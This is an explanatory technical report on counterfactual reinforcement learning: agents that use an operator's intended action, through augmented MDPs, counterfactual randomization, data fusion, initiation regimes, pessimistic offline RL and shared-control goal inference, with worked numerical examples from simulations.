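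A designer who knew nothing about mood or money would be misled by the physician's records. In them, 25% of low-level patients are healthy after either prescription, as are 15% of high-level patients. Bareinboim and colleagues note that such records also have the Markov property, so checking whether the current level summarizes the past would reveal no problem. An ordinary MDP fitted to them would still mispredict the effect of either treatment when an agent imposes it.

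The treatment also affects the patient's level at the next visit. According to the appendix, a patient with a low level has a 90% chance of a low level next time without the drug and 70% with it. A patient with a high level has a 30% chance of a low level next time without the drug and 80% with it. Neither mood nor money affects these chances.

Suppose now that a patient has a high level and the physician intends to give the drug. Withholding it gives a 75% chance of health today instead of 15%, but it lowers the chance of a low level next time from 80% to 30%. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, solving the augmented Bellman equation gives a total of 82.37 healthy visits from a low level and 82.24 from a high one, averaged over what the physician might intend. (Discounting makes the largest possible total 100.) The two options therefore compare as follows:

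- give the drug: 0.15 + 0.99 × (0.8 × 82.37 + 0.2 × 82.24) ≈ 81.67;
- withhold it: 0.75 + 0.99 × (0.3 × 82.37 + 0.7 × 82.24) ≈ 82.20.

The agent should withhold the drug, because doing so gains 0.6 of a healthy visit today and loses about 0.07 later. The same comparison favours opposing the physician in the other three states, so the best policy is always to do the opposite of what she intends.

This simple policy depends on the numbers. If a low level at the next visit were worth more than about 1.2 healthy visits, the agent should give the drug in this case, as the physician intends, even though it would probably make the patient worse today. The casino rule would wrongly withhold the drug because it is based only on the immediate outcome.

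### The planning simulation

Zhang and Bareinboim report the following totals, which are sums of rewards over the whole simulation.

| Who decides | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|
| Physician, left alone | 4,649 |
| Random choice | 12,147 |
| Experimental agent | 12,162 |
| Experimental agent with POMDP planning | 12,164 |
| Counterfactual agent | 19,650 |

The counterfactual agent earned 62% more than the experimental agent and over four times as much as the physician whose intentions it used. POMDP planning let an experimental agent remember earlier visits, but this barely helped because mood and money take new values at every visit. Agents that had to learn the model by trial and error ranked in the same order.

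This is a simulation with no human subjects. The "physician" is the XOR formula, and Zhang and Bareinboim chose the success rates so that its choices would always be wrong. The simulation shows that the method works as the theory predicts when the theory's assumptions are true. It does not show how often real physicians' intentions contain this kind of information.

The totals also don't quite agree with the appendix. The physician, the coin and the counterfactual agent each give the drug to half of the patients at each corticosteroid level, so these levels develop the same way under all three. By the printed tables, their patients should be healthy after 22%, 52% and 82% of visits. The reported totals are in slightly different proportions, but they fit almost perfectly if the transition table contains the chances of a high level at the next visit, rather than a low one as captioned. The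 rates are then 18.6%, 48.6% and 78.6%, which multiplied by 25,000 give 4,650, 12,150 and 19,650. The caption may be wrong, but opposing the physician is the best policy either way.

The experimental agent's total is harder to explain. The agent cannot improve a patient's chances today, but it can use the drug to make a low level more likely next time, and at a low level every way of choosing succeeds 10 percentage points more often. The best policy based on the level alone should therefore beat the coin by about 3% under either reading of the table. In the simulation, the agent beat the coin by only 0.1%. Zhang and Bareinboim describe the two as coinciding, which somewhat understates what an autonomous agent could do here, though correcting the total would barely reduce the counterfactual agent's lead.

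### When the agent can do without the operator

The guarantee from the single decision extends to sequences. If V*_exp is the highest expected total an experimental agent can reach and V*_ctf the highest a counterfactual agent can reach, then

V*_exp ≤ V*_ctf.

As before, this holds because the counterfactual agent can always ignore the intentions. Zhang and Bareinboim state the result for all environments of their general type, including those where hidden factors persist from step to step.

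The result compares agents with equally good memories. When hidden factors persist, an experimental agent that remembers every earlier outcome could do better than an agent that sees the operator's current intention but remembers nothing. The result also applies to the expected total reward, not to the reward at each step.

The two totals are equal if no hidden factor influences the operator's decision. In that case her intention depends only on the observed state and perhaps some randomness that affects nothing else. The agent would do equally well if it replaced her with a random number generator that produced "intentions" with the same frequencies in each state. A policy that uses these generated intentions is an experimental policy with some randomness, so the best experimental policy must be at least as good.

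This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Skalnes gives a more general test that uses the causal diagram. If the diagram implies that the intention is statistically independent of the reward under the agent's policy, observing the intention has no value. Observing it may also have no value when the diagram does not imply independence, because an arrow between two variables does not guarantee an effect. For example, the reward may always be 1. Only the actual probabilities can therefore show that consulting the operator is worthwhile.

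### Where the pair (s, x′) is not enough

The simple method requires the hidden factor to be new at each step and to play no part in producing the current state. If either condition fails, the pair (s, x′) may no longer summarize the past.

Suppose a bad mood raises a patient's corticosteroid level. A high reading is then evidence of a bad mood, but weaker evidence if the agent already expected a high reading given her last visit and treatment. The agent therefore needs to know about the last visit both to infer her mood and to interpret the physician's intention, which depends on the reading and the mood.

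Zhang and Bareinboim prove that this can happen with a small artificial example. At each step there are two hidden coins, v and w, each of which is 0 with probability 60%. The coin w helps to produce the current state, and both coins influence the operator:

- the first state is s = w;
- the operator intends x′ = s XOR v XOR w;
- the next state is s₊ = s XOR x XOR v XOR w₊.

At the first step the agent can work out both coins, since s is w and x′ equals v. At the second step, s and x′ together show only whether the two new coins are equal. An agent that remembers the first step knows everything that went into the second state except the new w, so it can work out w from the state and then v from the intention. It can then predict the third state correctly 60% of the time, because only the next w is unknown. An agent that has only s and x′ from the second step is right about 52% of the time.

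The experimental agent does not have this difficulty in this example. It never sees an intention to interpret, and the current state predicts the next state as well as the whole history would. An environment can thus have the experimental Markov property without the counterfactual one, so adding the intended action to the state is not always safe, even if the MDP worked well before.

The problem is easy to introduce by accident. Bareinboim and colleagues' formal definition of the model lets the hidden factor at each step affect the state at that same step, although in their stockroom example it affects only the next state. Under the definition as printed, the past can matter even to an experimental agent. The equations above follow the 2016 version, in which the hidden factor affects only the next state.

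Hidden factors that persist cause the same problem. A patient who is poor in March is probably still poor in April, so the physician's intended action in March is also evidence about the patient in April. An agent that looks only at the current pair ignores this evidence.

This may not make the agent's decisions worse. In the medical simulation, opposing the physician would remain the best policy even if each patient's mood and money never changed, because her intended treatment is the worse one in every row of the table. The agent's forecasts would be wrong for individual patients, but it would still make the right decisions. The loss is greater where a single intention is weak or ambiguous evidence but several together would be conclusive.

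### Keeping a belief about the hidden factor

For the general case, Zhang and Bareinboim turn the problem into a POMDP. The underlying state is (s, u), and at each step the agent observes s and the operator's intention x′. It keeps a belief b(u) about the hidden factor and updates it after every step:

b₊(u₊) = α · P(x′₊ | s₊, u₊) · Σ P(s₊, u₊ | s, u, do(x)) · b(u).

The sum over all values of u carries the old belief forward. For each possible new value u₊, it gives the probability of reaching that value together with the observed state s₊, after the agent executed x. The factor P(x′₊ | s₊, u₊) is the probability that the operator would intend what she now intends if the hidden factor were u₊. It raises the belief in values that make her intention likely and lowers it in the others. The constant α makes the new beliefs add up to 1. If the agent also sees the reward, it can use that as a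 further observation.

To see what the update adds, suppose that mood is the only hidden factor and that it stays the same from one visit to the next 90% of the time. The physician intends the drug for 80% of patients in a bad mood and 20% of those in a good one, and the corticosteroid level has nothing to do with mood. Before the first visit the agent puts the chance of a bad mood at 50%. The physician intends the drug, and the belief rises to 80%. By the next visit the mood may have changed, so the belief falls back to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If she intends the drug again, it rises to

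0.74 × 0.8 / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) ≈ 92%.

An agent that looked only at her current intention would still be at 80%. If she intends no drug at the second visit, the agent with a memory ends up at 42% and the one without at 20%, a difference that could easily change the decision.

For this update, the agent needs a good model of the operator, P(x′ | s, u), which describes how she responds to a factor u that the agent never observes. In the MDPUC, the agent needs only averages such as R(s, x′, x), which it can learn by recording intentions and outcomes, without knowing what u is.

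The update is quick to compute, but the best policy takes longer to find. In an MDPUC with two levels and two treatments, the agent has to plan for only four situations, but with a belief it has to plan for infinitely many combinations of probabilities. In the medical simulation, u has four possible values, so the belief consists of four probabilities, three of which can vary continuously and determine the fourth.

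Working with histories instead of beliefs doesn't help. Each visit brings one of four observations (a level and an intention) and then one of two treatments, so there are eight possibilities per visit and 8¹⁰, or more than a billion, possible histories after ten visits. Exact algorithms exist, such as incremental pruning, which repeatedly discards plans that are not the best for any belief. But in 2018 Zhang and Bareinboim called solving POMDPs "computationally hard in practice", and gave this as the reason for exploiting the special structure of the MDPUC wherever an environment has it.

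## Learning what an intended action predicts, from experiments and from records

The methods described so far assume that the agent knows E[Y_x | x′], the average outcome of executing x when the operator intends x′. This average has to be estimated for every pair of actions, which is much easier for some pairs than for others.

In a table with a row for each intended action and a column for each executed action, ordinary records fill only the diagonal, where the two actions are the same. A conventional randomized trial gives only one average per column, taken across all the rows.

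*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) concludes that no experiment can fill the remaining cells, because giving a person one treatment contradicts the evidence that she took another. Its example is the share of deaths among treated people that could have been avoided without the treatment. Once they have taken it, no experimenter can withhold it. According to *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025), most researchers still hold a general version of this view. But an experimenter who observes the decision before it takes effect can still change the treatment.

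### Counterfactual randomization

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl proposed the procedure in 2015. It has five steps:

1. Wait until the operator has decided, and intercept her decision before it takes effect.
2. Store the decision as x′.
3. Draw x at random, without regard to x′, and execute it.
4. Enter the outcome in the cell for the pair (x′, x).
5. Once every cell has enough entries, average each cell. From then on, for each x′, execute the x with the highest average in that row.

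In the casino, the customers who reach for machine 1 include drunk and sober people, in front of blinking and silent machines. The draw in step 3 does not depend on drunkenness or blinking, so the customers whom the agent lets play machine 1 have the same mixture, on average, as those whom it redirects to machine 2. Any systematic difference between a row's two cells is therefore due to the machines.

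The method doesn't need much data when the effects are this large. After 200 plays, each of the four cells has about 50 entries, with seven or eight wins in each matching cell and 22 or 23 in each of the others. The difference of 30 percentage points is about 3.5 times its standard error, so the agent will nearly always pick the right machine for each inclination.

For a sequence of decisions, the agent also indexes each outcome by state, and it records the next state and the operator's next intention. It uses these records to estimate the reward function R and the transition function T of the augmented MDP.

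The draw in step 3 can be uneven, as long as every action has a known chance greater than zero. An agent could follow the operator 90% of the time and overrule her the other 10%, which would limit the harm if she is usually right. Filling the cells in which the two actions differ would then take five times as long as with a fair draw.

### Exploring with upper confidence bounds

Random draws waste plays on actions that already look bad. Bandit algorithms avoid this by shifting gradually towards the better actions, and the agent can do the same by treating each intention as a separate bandit problem. One standard method computes an optimistic estimate for each action, called an upper confidence bound, and executes the action with the highest one:

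U(x′, x) = m(x′, x) + √(2 ln t / n).

Here m(x′, x) is the average outcome in the cell, n is the number of its entries, and t is the number of times the operator has intended x′. The second term is large for cells with few entries, so the agent keeps trying an action until it has good evidence that another is better.

Suppose customers have reached for machine 1 forty times. The agent let ten of them play it, and two won. It redirected the other thirty to machine 2, and thirteen won. The bounds are 0.20 + 0.86 = 1.06 for machine 1 and 0.43 + 0.50 = 0.93 for machine 2, so the agent lets the next customer play machine 1, although it has the lower average. After 400 such customers, the figures might be 9 wins in 60 plays on machine 1 and 153 wins in 340 on machine 2. The bounds are now 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.60 and 0.45 + 0.19 = 0.64, so the agent redirects the next customer to machine 2.

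### The cost of a larger table

With k actions, the counterfactual agent has to fill k² cells, while the experimental agent estimates only k averages. If there are ten actions and each average takes 100 observations, the experimental agent needs about 1,000 decisions, and the counterfactual agent needs about 10,000 if the operator intends each action equally often. If she intends one action only 2% of the time and the agent draws evenly among the ten, each cell in that action's row gets an entry once in 500 decisions on average, so 100 entries take about 50,000 decisions. In a sequential problem, the agent needs a separate table for every state.

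Learning a separate row for each intention can be worthwhile only if the operator is informative. To limit the loss when the operator isn't, the agent can start with a single row for all intentions and split it only when the data show that the rows differ. But in an environment like the casino, the agent would find the two machines equally good on average and might not check whether the rows differ. It therefore has to record the intentions from the start and compare the rows, even while it is acting on the pooled averages.

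### Learning online in the simulated clinic

Zhang and Bareinboim tested counterfactual randomization in their medical simulation, this time without giving the agents the success rates or transition probabilities. Both agents used Mormax, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment from the agent's own experience.

| Who decides | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Physician, left alone | 19.2 |
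| Random choice | 49.2 |
| Experimental agent | 50.2 |
| Counterfactual agent | 79.3 |
| Counterfactual agent with 5,000 past records | 79.2 |

If the averages are healthy visits per hundred, the simulation's success rates imply that the coin outperforms the physician by 30 points and the counterfactual agent outperforms the coin by another 30. The experimental agent finished one point ahead of the coin, close to the small gain available to an agent that observes only the corticosteroid level.

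The last agent in the table began with 5,000 records of the physician's own decisions. Zhang and Bareinboim used them to fill the matching cells, where

R(s, x, x) = E[Y | s, x] and T(s₊, x′₊ | s, x, x) = P(s₊, x′₊ | s, x).

The quantities on the right are averages and frequencies in the records. The agent with records converged after 2 episodes, compared with 25 for the agent without them, and both eventually performed equally well.

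Learning time fell by more than 90%, although only half of the table came from the records. This is probably in part because this physician is always wrong. She succeeds so rarely in the records that the agent has reason to try almost any alternative at once. A good physician's records would give the agent less reason to experiment, though it would still have to find the few cases in which overruling her helps.

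The shortcut also requires the records to describe the operator the agent will work with. If the hospital has since hired a different physician, her intention to give the drug may be evidence of something else, so the old averages should be kept separate from hers.

### Combining records with a trial

Sometimes both records and a conventional trial exist before the agent starts. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, showed how to combine the two with what the agent learns for itself. As *Fusion ORL* (2023), a set of notes on their method, explains, the agent starts with the choices and payouts of other players, and with experimental results. The equation that connects them is

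E[Y | do(x)] = Σ P(x′) · E[Y_x | x′],

where the sum runs over all the intentions. The trial supplies the left side. The records supply the frequency P(x′) of each intention and the one term in which x′ equals x. With two machines, only one term is missing, and the agent can solve for it, as in the casino.

With three machines, the agent has to find one of the two missing terms for each machine by experiment. Suppose customers reach for each machine a third of the time, and machine 1 pays 40% in the trial and 20% in the records of those who chose it. If the agent's experiments show that machine 1 pays 60% to customers who reached for machine 2, it must pay 3 × 40 − 20 − 60 = 40% to those who reached for machine 3, even if the agent has never tried that combination. In general, with k actions, records and a trial reduce the number of cells that need experiments from k² to k² − 2k. The proportional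 saving shrinks as the number of actions grows: experiments are needed for none of the four cells with two actions, three of the nine with three, and 80 of the 100 with ten.

Once the agent tries the last combination, it has two estimates for the same cell and can weight each by the inverse of its variance. If direct experience gives 50% with a standard error of 10 points and the equation gives 40% with a standard error of 5, the equation's estimate gets four times the weight, and the combined estimate is 42%. Each new observation in one cell therefore also improves the estimates for others in its column.

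Forney and colleagues tested their strategy in a Thompson sampling agent using simulations, where the trial, the records and the agent's own plays can all come from the same population. Real trials often recruit unrepresentative participants, and the equation then combines averages from different populations.

### Which counterfactual quantities an experiment can reach

Counterfactual randomization showed that experimenters can sample at least one counterfactual distribution directly. To find out which others they can sample, Raghavan and Bareinboim developed an algorithm that takes a causal diagram, a list of the physical actions the experimenter can perform, and the distribution she wants to sample. It determines whether those actions allow her to sample that distribution.

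In a conventional trial, a random draw replaces the doctor's natural decision, whereas in counterfactual randomization the doctor still makes that decision and the draw changes only the treatment the patient receives.

The same method works in other cases where an experimenter can intervene between a cause and one of its effects. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a program that analyses traffic videos treats red cars differently. She can't repaint the cars, but she can randomly change their colour in the footage. The program then responds to the new colour, while the real car's colour and everything associated with it, such as the sort of person who buys a red car, stay the same.

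Intervening between a cause and one of its effects also leaves its other effects unchanged. If a patient hears her doctor recommend surgery and is then randomly assigned tablets, the assignment changes her treatment but not what she heard. Her disappointment may affect her recovery, in which case the experiment measures the effect of tablets after a recommendation of surgery. This may be the right quantity if patients will also hear the doctor's recommendation in the future system, but it is not the effect of tablets on patients who never heard the recommendation.

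Experiments still can't measure some quantities. Suppose each of two drugs cures half of a doctor's patients. The same patients might recover with either drug, or each drug might cure exactly the patients on whom the other fails. An experiment that gives each patient one drug can't distinguish these possibilities, even if it records which drug the doctor intended to give. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* gives an example of such a quantity, which experiments can't determine unless researchers add assumptions, such as that treatment never harms anybody. The counterfactual agent doesn't need to know which patients would recover with either drug. It compares averages within a row of the table, and counterfactual randomization measures those.

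### Larger causal bandits

A casino has one thing to control, but a hospital may be able to set a patient's diet, drug, dose and exercise, each of which may affect the others. Park and Lee study such problems as structural causal bandits, in which an action specifies which variables to set and what values to give them. If the agent can set each of five two-valued variables either way or leave it alone, it has 3⁵ = 243 actions to choose from. It has even more if it can also show different versions of a variable to different parts of the system, as the auditor does with the colour of a car.

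Park and Lee use the causal diagram to shorten this list before the agent collects any data. If diet affects recovery only through body weight, and the agent sets weight directly, then setting diet as well has no further effect on recovery, so the combined action is redundant. Other actions may be distinct but never better than some alternative in any model that fits the diagram. The method removes both kinds and keeps at least one optimal action, without identifying which one. For the counterfactual version, the designer must state which interceptions are physically possible, and the method considers only those.

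The reduction helps with large tables, but its guarantee holds only if the diagram is correct. If the diet also affects recovery directly and the diagram omits this effect, the method may discard the best action before anyone tries it. The experiments use causal models that Park and Lee specified themselves, so they show how much a correct diagram reduces exploration.

### When nobody may overrule the doctor

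In medicine, step 3 of counterfactual randomization is often unacceptable. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet therefore looked for other ways to find a superoptimal regime, which takes the doctor's own choice as an input. They call this choice the natural treatment value, meaning the treatment the patient would get if the regime did not assign one.

For a single decision between two treatments, a conventional trial and ordinary records are enough. Laurendeau and colleagues restate the formula. In the notation used here, the average outcome of treatment x among patients for whom the doctor intends the other treatment is

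(E[Y | do(x), l] − P(x | l) · E[Y | x, l]) / (1 − P(x | l)),

where l again stands for the recorded measurements. The first term comes from the trial and everything else from the records. It is the casino calculation again, done separately for each type of patient. In the clinic from the introduction, treatment 0 cures 40% of patients in a trial and none of the 20% to whom the doctor gives it, so it would cure 0.40 / 0.80 = 50% of the rest.

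The formula is valid under three conditions:

- Consistency: a treatment has the same effect whether the doctor chose it or the rule assigned it.
- Positivity: for patients with any given measurements, the doctor sometimes chooses one treatment and sometimes the other.
- A common population: the trial measures the average effect for the same kind of patients as those in the records.

Researchers who learn a treatment rule from records alone usually also assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. The formula doesn't require this assumption, and if it were true, there would be no point in using the doctor's choice.

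Even when the positivity condition holds, the formula can magnify errors if the doctor rarely departs from one treatment. If she gives treatment x to 95% of patients with certain measurements, the formula divides by 0.05, and an error of 2 percentage points in the trial average becomes an error of 40 points. Her choice may be most informative about the few patients to whom she gives something else, and the data on those patients are the most limited.

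The third condition is partly testable. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to 80% of her patients and 70% of those recover, while only half of the patients who get it in a trial recover. The formula then gives a recovery rate on the drug of (0.50 − 0.56) / 0.20 = −30% for her other patients, which is impossible. Unless this is sampling error, either the trial patients differ from hers or the drug works differently when she chooses it. A result between 0 and 100% does not prove that the conditions hold.

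### Why two decisions are harder than one

Laurendeau and colleagues use the treatment of chronic back pain as their example. An American trial, BEST, first randomly assigned 630 patients to either the drug duloxetine or a self-care programme. Three months later, it randomly assigned them to either exercise and manual therapy or a form of psychotherapy. The trial didn't record what a doctor would have recommended.

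A designer who has records of ordinary practice as well as the trial may want to know how patients would do if a doctor chose the first treatment and an algorithm chose the second. The trial assigned both treatments at random, and in the records a doctor chose both. Neither includes patients whose doctor chose duloxetine first and whose second treatment was then assigned at random, so the single-decision formula can't be applied. Laurendeau and colleagues prove that this combination of data is in general insufficient, and describe three study designs that would provide the missing data.

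| Design | What happens at each decision | Groups with two decisions | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records plus a conventional trial | A lot at the start decides whether doctors or further lots choose all treatments | 5 | Best rule based on measurements alone |
| Sequential entry | A lot decides whether the patient stays with the doctor or enters a trial for good | 7 | Also the best initiation regime |
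| Recorded intentions | The doctor states her choice, then a lot decides | 4 | Also the best superoptimal regime |
| Three arms | The doctor states her choice, then a lot picks one treatment, the other, or hers | 9 | Also the best superoptimal regime |

The third design repeats counterfactual randomization at every decision. It needs the fewest groups and provides the most information, but nobody has yet run such a trial over a sequence of decisions. The doctor would have to state a preference each time, knowing that the action will be chosen at random. Laurendeau and colleagues doubt that her answers would stay reliable, since she would have little reason to think carefully about them.

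Sequential entry avoids this because patients always receive the treatment their doctor chooses until they enter the trial, and after that nobody asks the doctor what she would choose. Some studies already use nearly this design. In one, researchers recruited and followed 856 women aged 45 to 64, then offered treatment to a random selection of those with frequent or severe hot flushes. The study would have had the required form if the researchers had also recorded the women's earlier treatments and symptoms.

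### Initiation regimes

Sequential entry can find an initiation regime, a type of rule that Laurendeau and colleagues introduced in September 2026. The doctor treats the patient as she sees fit until an algorithm departs from her choice for the first time. From then on, the algorithm makes all the decisions. It uses the patient's measurements and the doctor's choices up to and including the one it overruled, with no further input from her. The switch can happen at different times for different patients.

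Always following the doctor is an initiation regime, and so is letting the algorithm decide everything from the start, so the best initiation regime is at least as good as either. Laurendeau and colleagues write in their abstract that it is guaranteed to "outperform" both, but they prove only that it does no worse, and that it does better in some environments. The guarantee applies only to the true best regime, so one that researchers have estimated from a few hundred patients may be worse than the doctor.

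In exchange for these advantages, the designer gives up the operator's intentions after the switch. The loss depends on how long the doctor's information stays useful. In the medical simulation, mood and money take new values at every visit. An initiation regime could overrule the physician at the first visit, which would raise the chance of health that day by 30 percentage points. It would then have to rely on the corticosteroid level at every later visit. Over ten visits, it would gain about 0.3 healthy visits over the experimental agent, while the counterfactual agent would gain about 3. An initiation regime is thus a poor substitute for a permanent operator in the environments where she is most useful.

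It suits cases in which the doctor's advantage is greatest at the start. She may notice early on that a patient is frail or unlikely to take his tablets, but after some months the same facts show up in measurements of his response to treatment. Laurendeau and colleagues point to a 1998 trial of anticoagulants, drugs whose dose needs frequent adjustment. For 79% of the patients in the computer group, doctors chose the dose for the first three weeks, until the program had enough history for them to trust it. The computer group's blood values were closer to target than those of patients under standard care. The trial didn't compare this sequence with computer dosing from the first day, so we can't tell from it whether the early weeks with the doctor helped.

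For the back-pain example, Laurendeau and colleagues had no real records of doctors' decisions. They simulated a trial with 630 patients and an observational study with 1,000, estimated the regimes, and scored them on 20,000 more simulated patients, with higher scores being better.

| Regime, estimated from sequential entry | Original simulation | Modified simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide | 9.80 | 8.64 |
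| Algorithm decides | 9.88 | 10.55 |
| Initiation regime | 10.10 | 11.23 |

In the original simulation, the initiation regime gains 0.22 points over the algorithm. The gain rises to 0.68 in the modified simulation, where Laurendeau and colleagues changed how the hidden factor alters the effects of the treatments. The real pain scale ends at 10, so the simulated scores don't correspond to points a patient could report. Their estimators also had the correct mathematical form for the simulated data, which researchers can't count on with real data. The results show that the regime can be found with data of this size under favourable conditions, but they provide no evidence that back-pain doctors have the kind of information it would use.

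### Worst-case bounds from records alone

If no trial has been run and none can be, the cells off the diagonal, where the intended and actual actions differ, stay empty, but the designer can still work out what they might contain. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) starts from the transition probabilities P(s₊ | s, x′, x), which give the next state when a demonstrator intends x′ and x happens. These probabilities must match the records where x equals x′, but the records don't constrain them where x and x′ differ.

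The resulting bounds are wide in the clinic from the introduction. The doctor gives treatment 1 to 80% of patients, of whom 37.5% recover. If everybody got treatment 1, at least 0.8 × 37.5 = 30% would recover, and at most 50%, depending on the fifth of patients who now get treatment 0. None of that fifth recover, so the bounds for treatment 0 are 0% and 80%. A designer who chooses by the worst case picks treatment 1. The true rates are 30% for treatment 1 and 40% for treatment 0, so the designer is guaranteed a recovery rate of at least 30% but has picked the worse treatment.

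For an agent that sees the doctor's intention, the recovery rate in each empty cell could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the worst case of overruling her is always that nobody recovers. Worst-case reasoning from records alone therefore never gives a counterfactual agent a positive reason to overrule the doctor. It is useful mainly to an agent that has to act without her, which is the case Huang and colleagues consider.

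In their main example, an agent has to reach a goal either by a short corridor beside a pool of lava or by a long safe route. A wind that changes at every step can push it into the lava. The demonstrator feels the wind and waits when it is dangerous, so the records consist almost entirely of successful walks down the corridor. An agent that can't feel the wind and learns from these records in the usual way will take the corridor and often die.

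Huang and colleagues' method fits a transition model to the records where the intended and executed actions match. Where the actions differ, it pushes the model's predictions towards bad outcomes, which it takes from a second set of demonstrations by an unskilled or random player. The agent then trains in this model. If the model contained the true worst case, the estimated chance of reaching the goal could never exceed the real chance. The trained model only approximates the worst case, so this guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the agent they tested.

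Continuous actions, such as steering angles, need a further assumption. A demonstrator almost never chooses exactly the same angle twice, so knowing what happens when the intended angle is executed would place no limit on what happens when the executed angle differs by even a hundredth of a degree. Huang and colleagues assume that similar pairs of intended and executed actions lead to similar outcomes. Suppose each degree of difference can shift the next position by at most 10 centimetres on average. Turning the wheel 14 degrees when the demonstrator intended 10 then gives an average next position within 40 centimetres of one that can be estimated from the records. The bounds widen as the correction grows. The 10-centimetre limit must also be assumed, because the records contain no corrections from which to estimate it.

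They tried the method on three simulated tasks and compared it with four standard ones, including the contrastive method on which it builds.

| Task | Hidden danger | Contrastive method reaches the goal | Pessimistic method reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windy corridor | Wind, new at each step | 51% | 92% |
| Point maze | Three swamp cells, each active 30% of the time | 35% | 100% |
| Ant maze | Two rockfall zones, each active in 40% of episodes | 63% | 82% |

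In the point maze, the contrastive method did about as well as chance, which is the 0.7³ = 34% probability that all three swamp cells are inactive. The pessimistic agent always took the detour. In the corridor, it always took the safe route, which is 39 steps long instead of 13. An agent that could see the demonstrator's intended action would know when the wind was dangerous and could use the short route, so the pessimistic agent takes 26 extra steps because it lacks that information.

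For the third task, the ant maze, Huang and colleagues also trained the model on forced crossings, in which the simulation overrode the demonstrator's decision to wait and recorded the collisions that followed. These are entries for off-diagonal cells, so the improvement from 63% to 82% doesn't come from ordinary records alone.

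## Shared control: the operator's input as evidence about the goal

A robot arm's software, like the drone's in the introduction, has to infer the operator's goal from how she moves the joystick. If the arm is helping her pick up an object, lifting the cup is a success only if she wanted the cup.

*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) traces shared control to 1963, when Ray Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were imprecise. Most later systems were designed as if the goal were already known, but more recent ones infer it from the operator's input.

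### Inferring the goal from the joystick

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) treats the goal as the hidden part of the state in a POMDP. In this report's notation, the goal g takes the place of the hidden factor u, the joystick command is the intended action x′, and the robot arm's movement is the executed action x. The software needs a list of possible goals, a prior probability for each, and a model of how people steer towards each one.

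The model assumes that people roughly minimize the cost of reaching their goal, such as the time it takes. The more a command would add to that cost, the less likely they are to give it:

P(x′ | s, g) = exp(V_g(s) − Q_g(s, x′)).

Q_g(s, x′) is the total cost of reaching goal g from position s if the operator begins with command x′. V_g(s) is a constant that makes the probabilities of all commands add up to 1. Both are costs, so lower values are better.

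Suppose a cup stands to the left of the robot's hand and a canteen to the right, and the operator can push the joystick left, forward or right. With the extra costs in the second column, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Command | Extra cost if she wants the cup | Probability if she wants the cup | Probability if she wants the canteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 60% | 10% |
| Forward | 0.7 | 30% | 30% |
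| Right | 1.8 | 10% | 60% |

If both goals are equally likely at first and she pushes left, the probability that she wants the cup rises to

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86%.

A push forward would leave the probability at 86%, because that command is equally likely under both goals. A second push to the left would raise it to 97%. The prior also matters. If she is known to take the cup four times out of five, the probability starts at 80%, and a single push to the right lowers it only to 40%.

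This inference depends on people steering towards what they want. The gamblers in the casino always reach for the machine that pays less, so an agent using this inference would conclude that they want to lose. An agent that has to infer the goal can't tell a mistake from an unusual preference.

Dragan and Srinivasa use a shortcut that needs only the starting point and the current position. For each goal, it measures how much longer the operator's route is than a straight path from the start. Suppose the hand has moved 30 cm and is now 30 cm from the cup and 40 cm from the canteen. The cup is nearer, but the straight path from the start was 35 cm to the cup and 68 cm to the canteen. She has made a detour of 25 cm if she wants the cup and only 2 cm if she wants the canteen, so the canteen is the more likely goal.

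The shortcut fails once the robot starts helping, because the robot then causes part of the movement. If the robot guesses that the operator wants the cup and moves the hand towards it, the shortcut counts that movement as evidence for the guess, and the cup's probability rises without any new input from her. To avoid this, Javdani and colleagues update the probabilities using only her commands, not the path of the hand.

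### Acting before the goal is certain

Many systems wait until they are confident of one goal and then help with that goal. Javdani and colleagues' software helps from the start, by choosing the movement x with the lowest expected cost,

Σ b(g) · Q_g(s, x′, x),

where b(g) is the current probability of goal g and the sum runs over all the goals.

Suppose both objects are 40 cm ahead of the hand, with the cup 30 cm to the left and the canteen 30 cm to the right, so each is 50 cm away. The robot can move the hand 10 cm, and the cost is the distance that remains afterwards.

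| Movement | Distance left to the cup | Distance left to the canteen | Average if the cup has 50% | Average if the cup has 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm |
| Towards the cup | 40.0 cm | 48.2 cm | 44.1 cm | 41.2 cm |
| Towards the canteen | 48.2 cm | 40.0 cm | 44.1 cm | 47.0 cm |

When both objects are equally likely to be her goal, the robot moves straight ahead, which helps in either case. Straight ahead remains the best of these three movements until the probability of one goal passes about 70%. Once the hand is directly between the two objects, moving towards one means moving away from the other, so the robot has to wait for her to show a preference.

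An exact solution of the POMDP would account for what the software will learn from the operator's later commands, but this is generally too hard to compute when positions and movements are continuous. Hindsight optimization instead assumes that the goal will become known right after the next movement, so the software can solve the problem separately for each goal and average the costs. Javdani and colleagues simplified this further in their experiments by assuming that the operator would let go of the joystick and the robot would finish alone.

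Because the method assumes that the goal is about to become known, it never moves the hand just to gather information, for example to a place where her next command would show more clearly whether she wants the cup or the canteen. Javdani and colleagues don't consider this a great loss, because the operator keeps giving commands anyway and earlier research suggests that people find it frustrating when a machine uses them as a source of answers.

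### Blending two commands

The main alternative is to let the robot work out its own command and average it with the operator's. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, showed that many existing systems can be described in this way. If r is the robot's command for the goal it considers most likely, the arm executes

x = (1 − w) · x′ + w · r,

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. A system in which the robot suddenly takes over is one whose weight jumps from 0 to 1.

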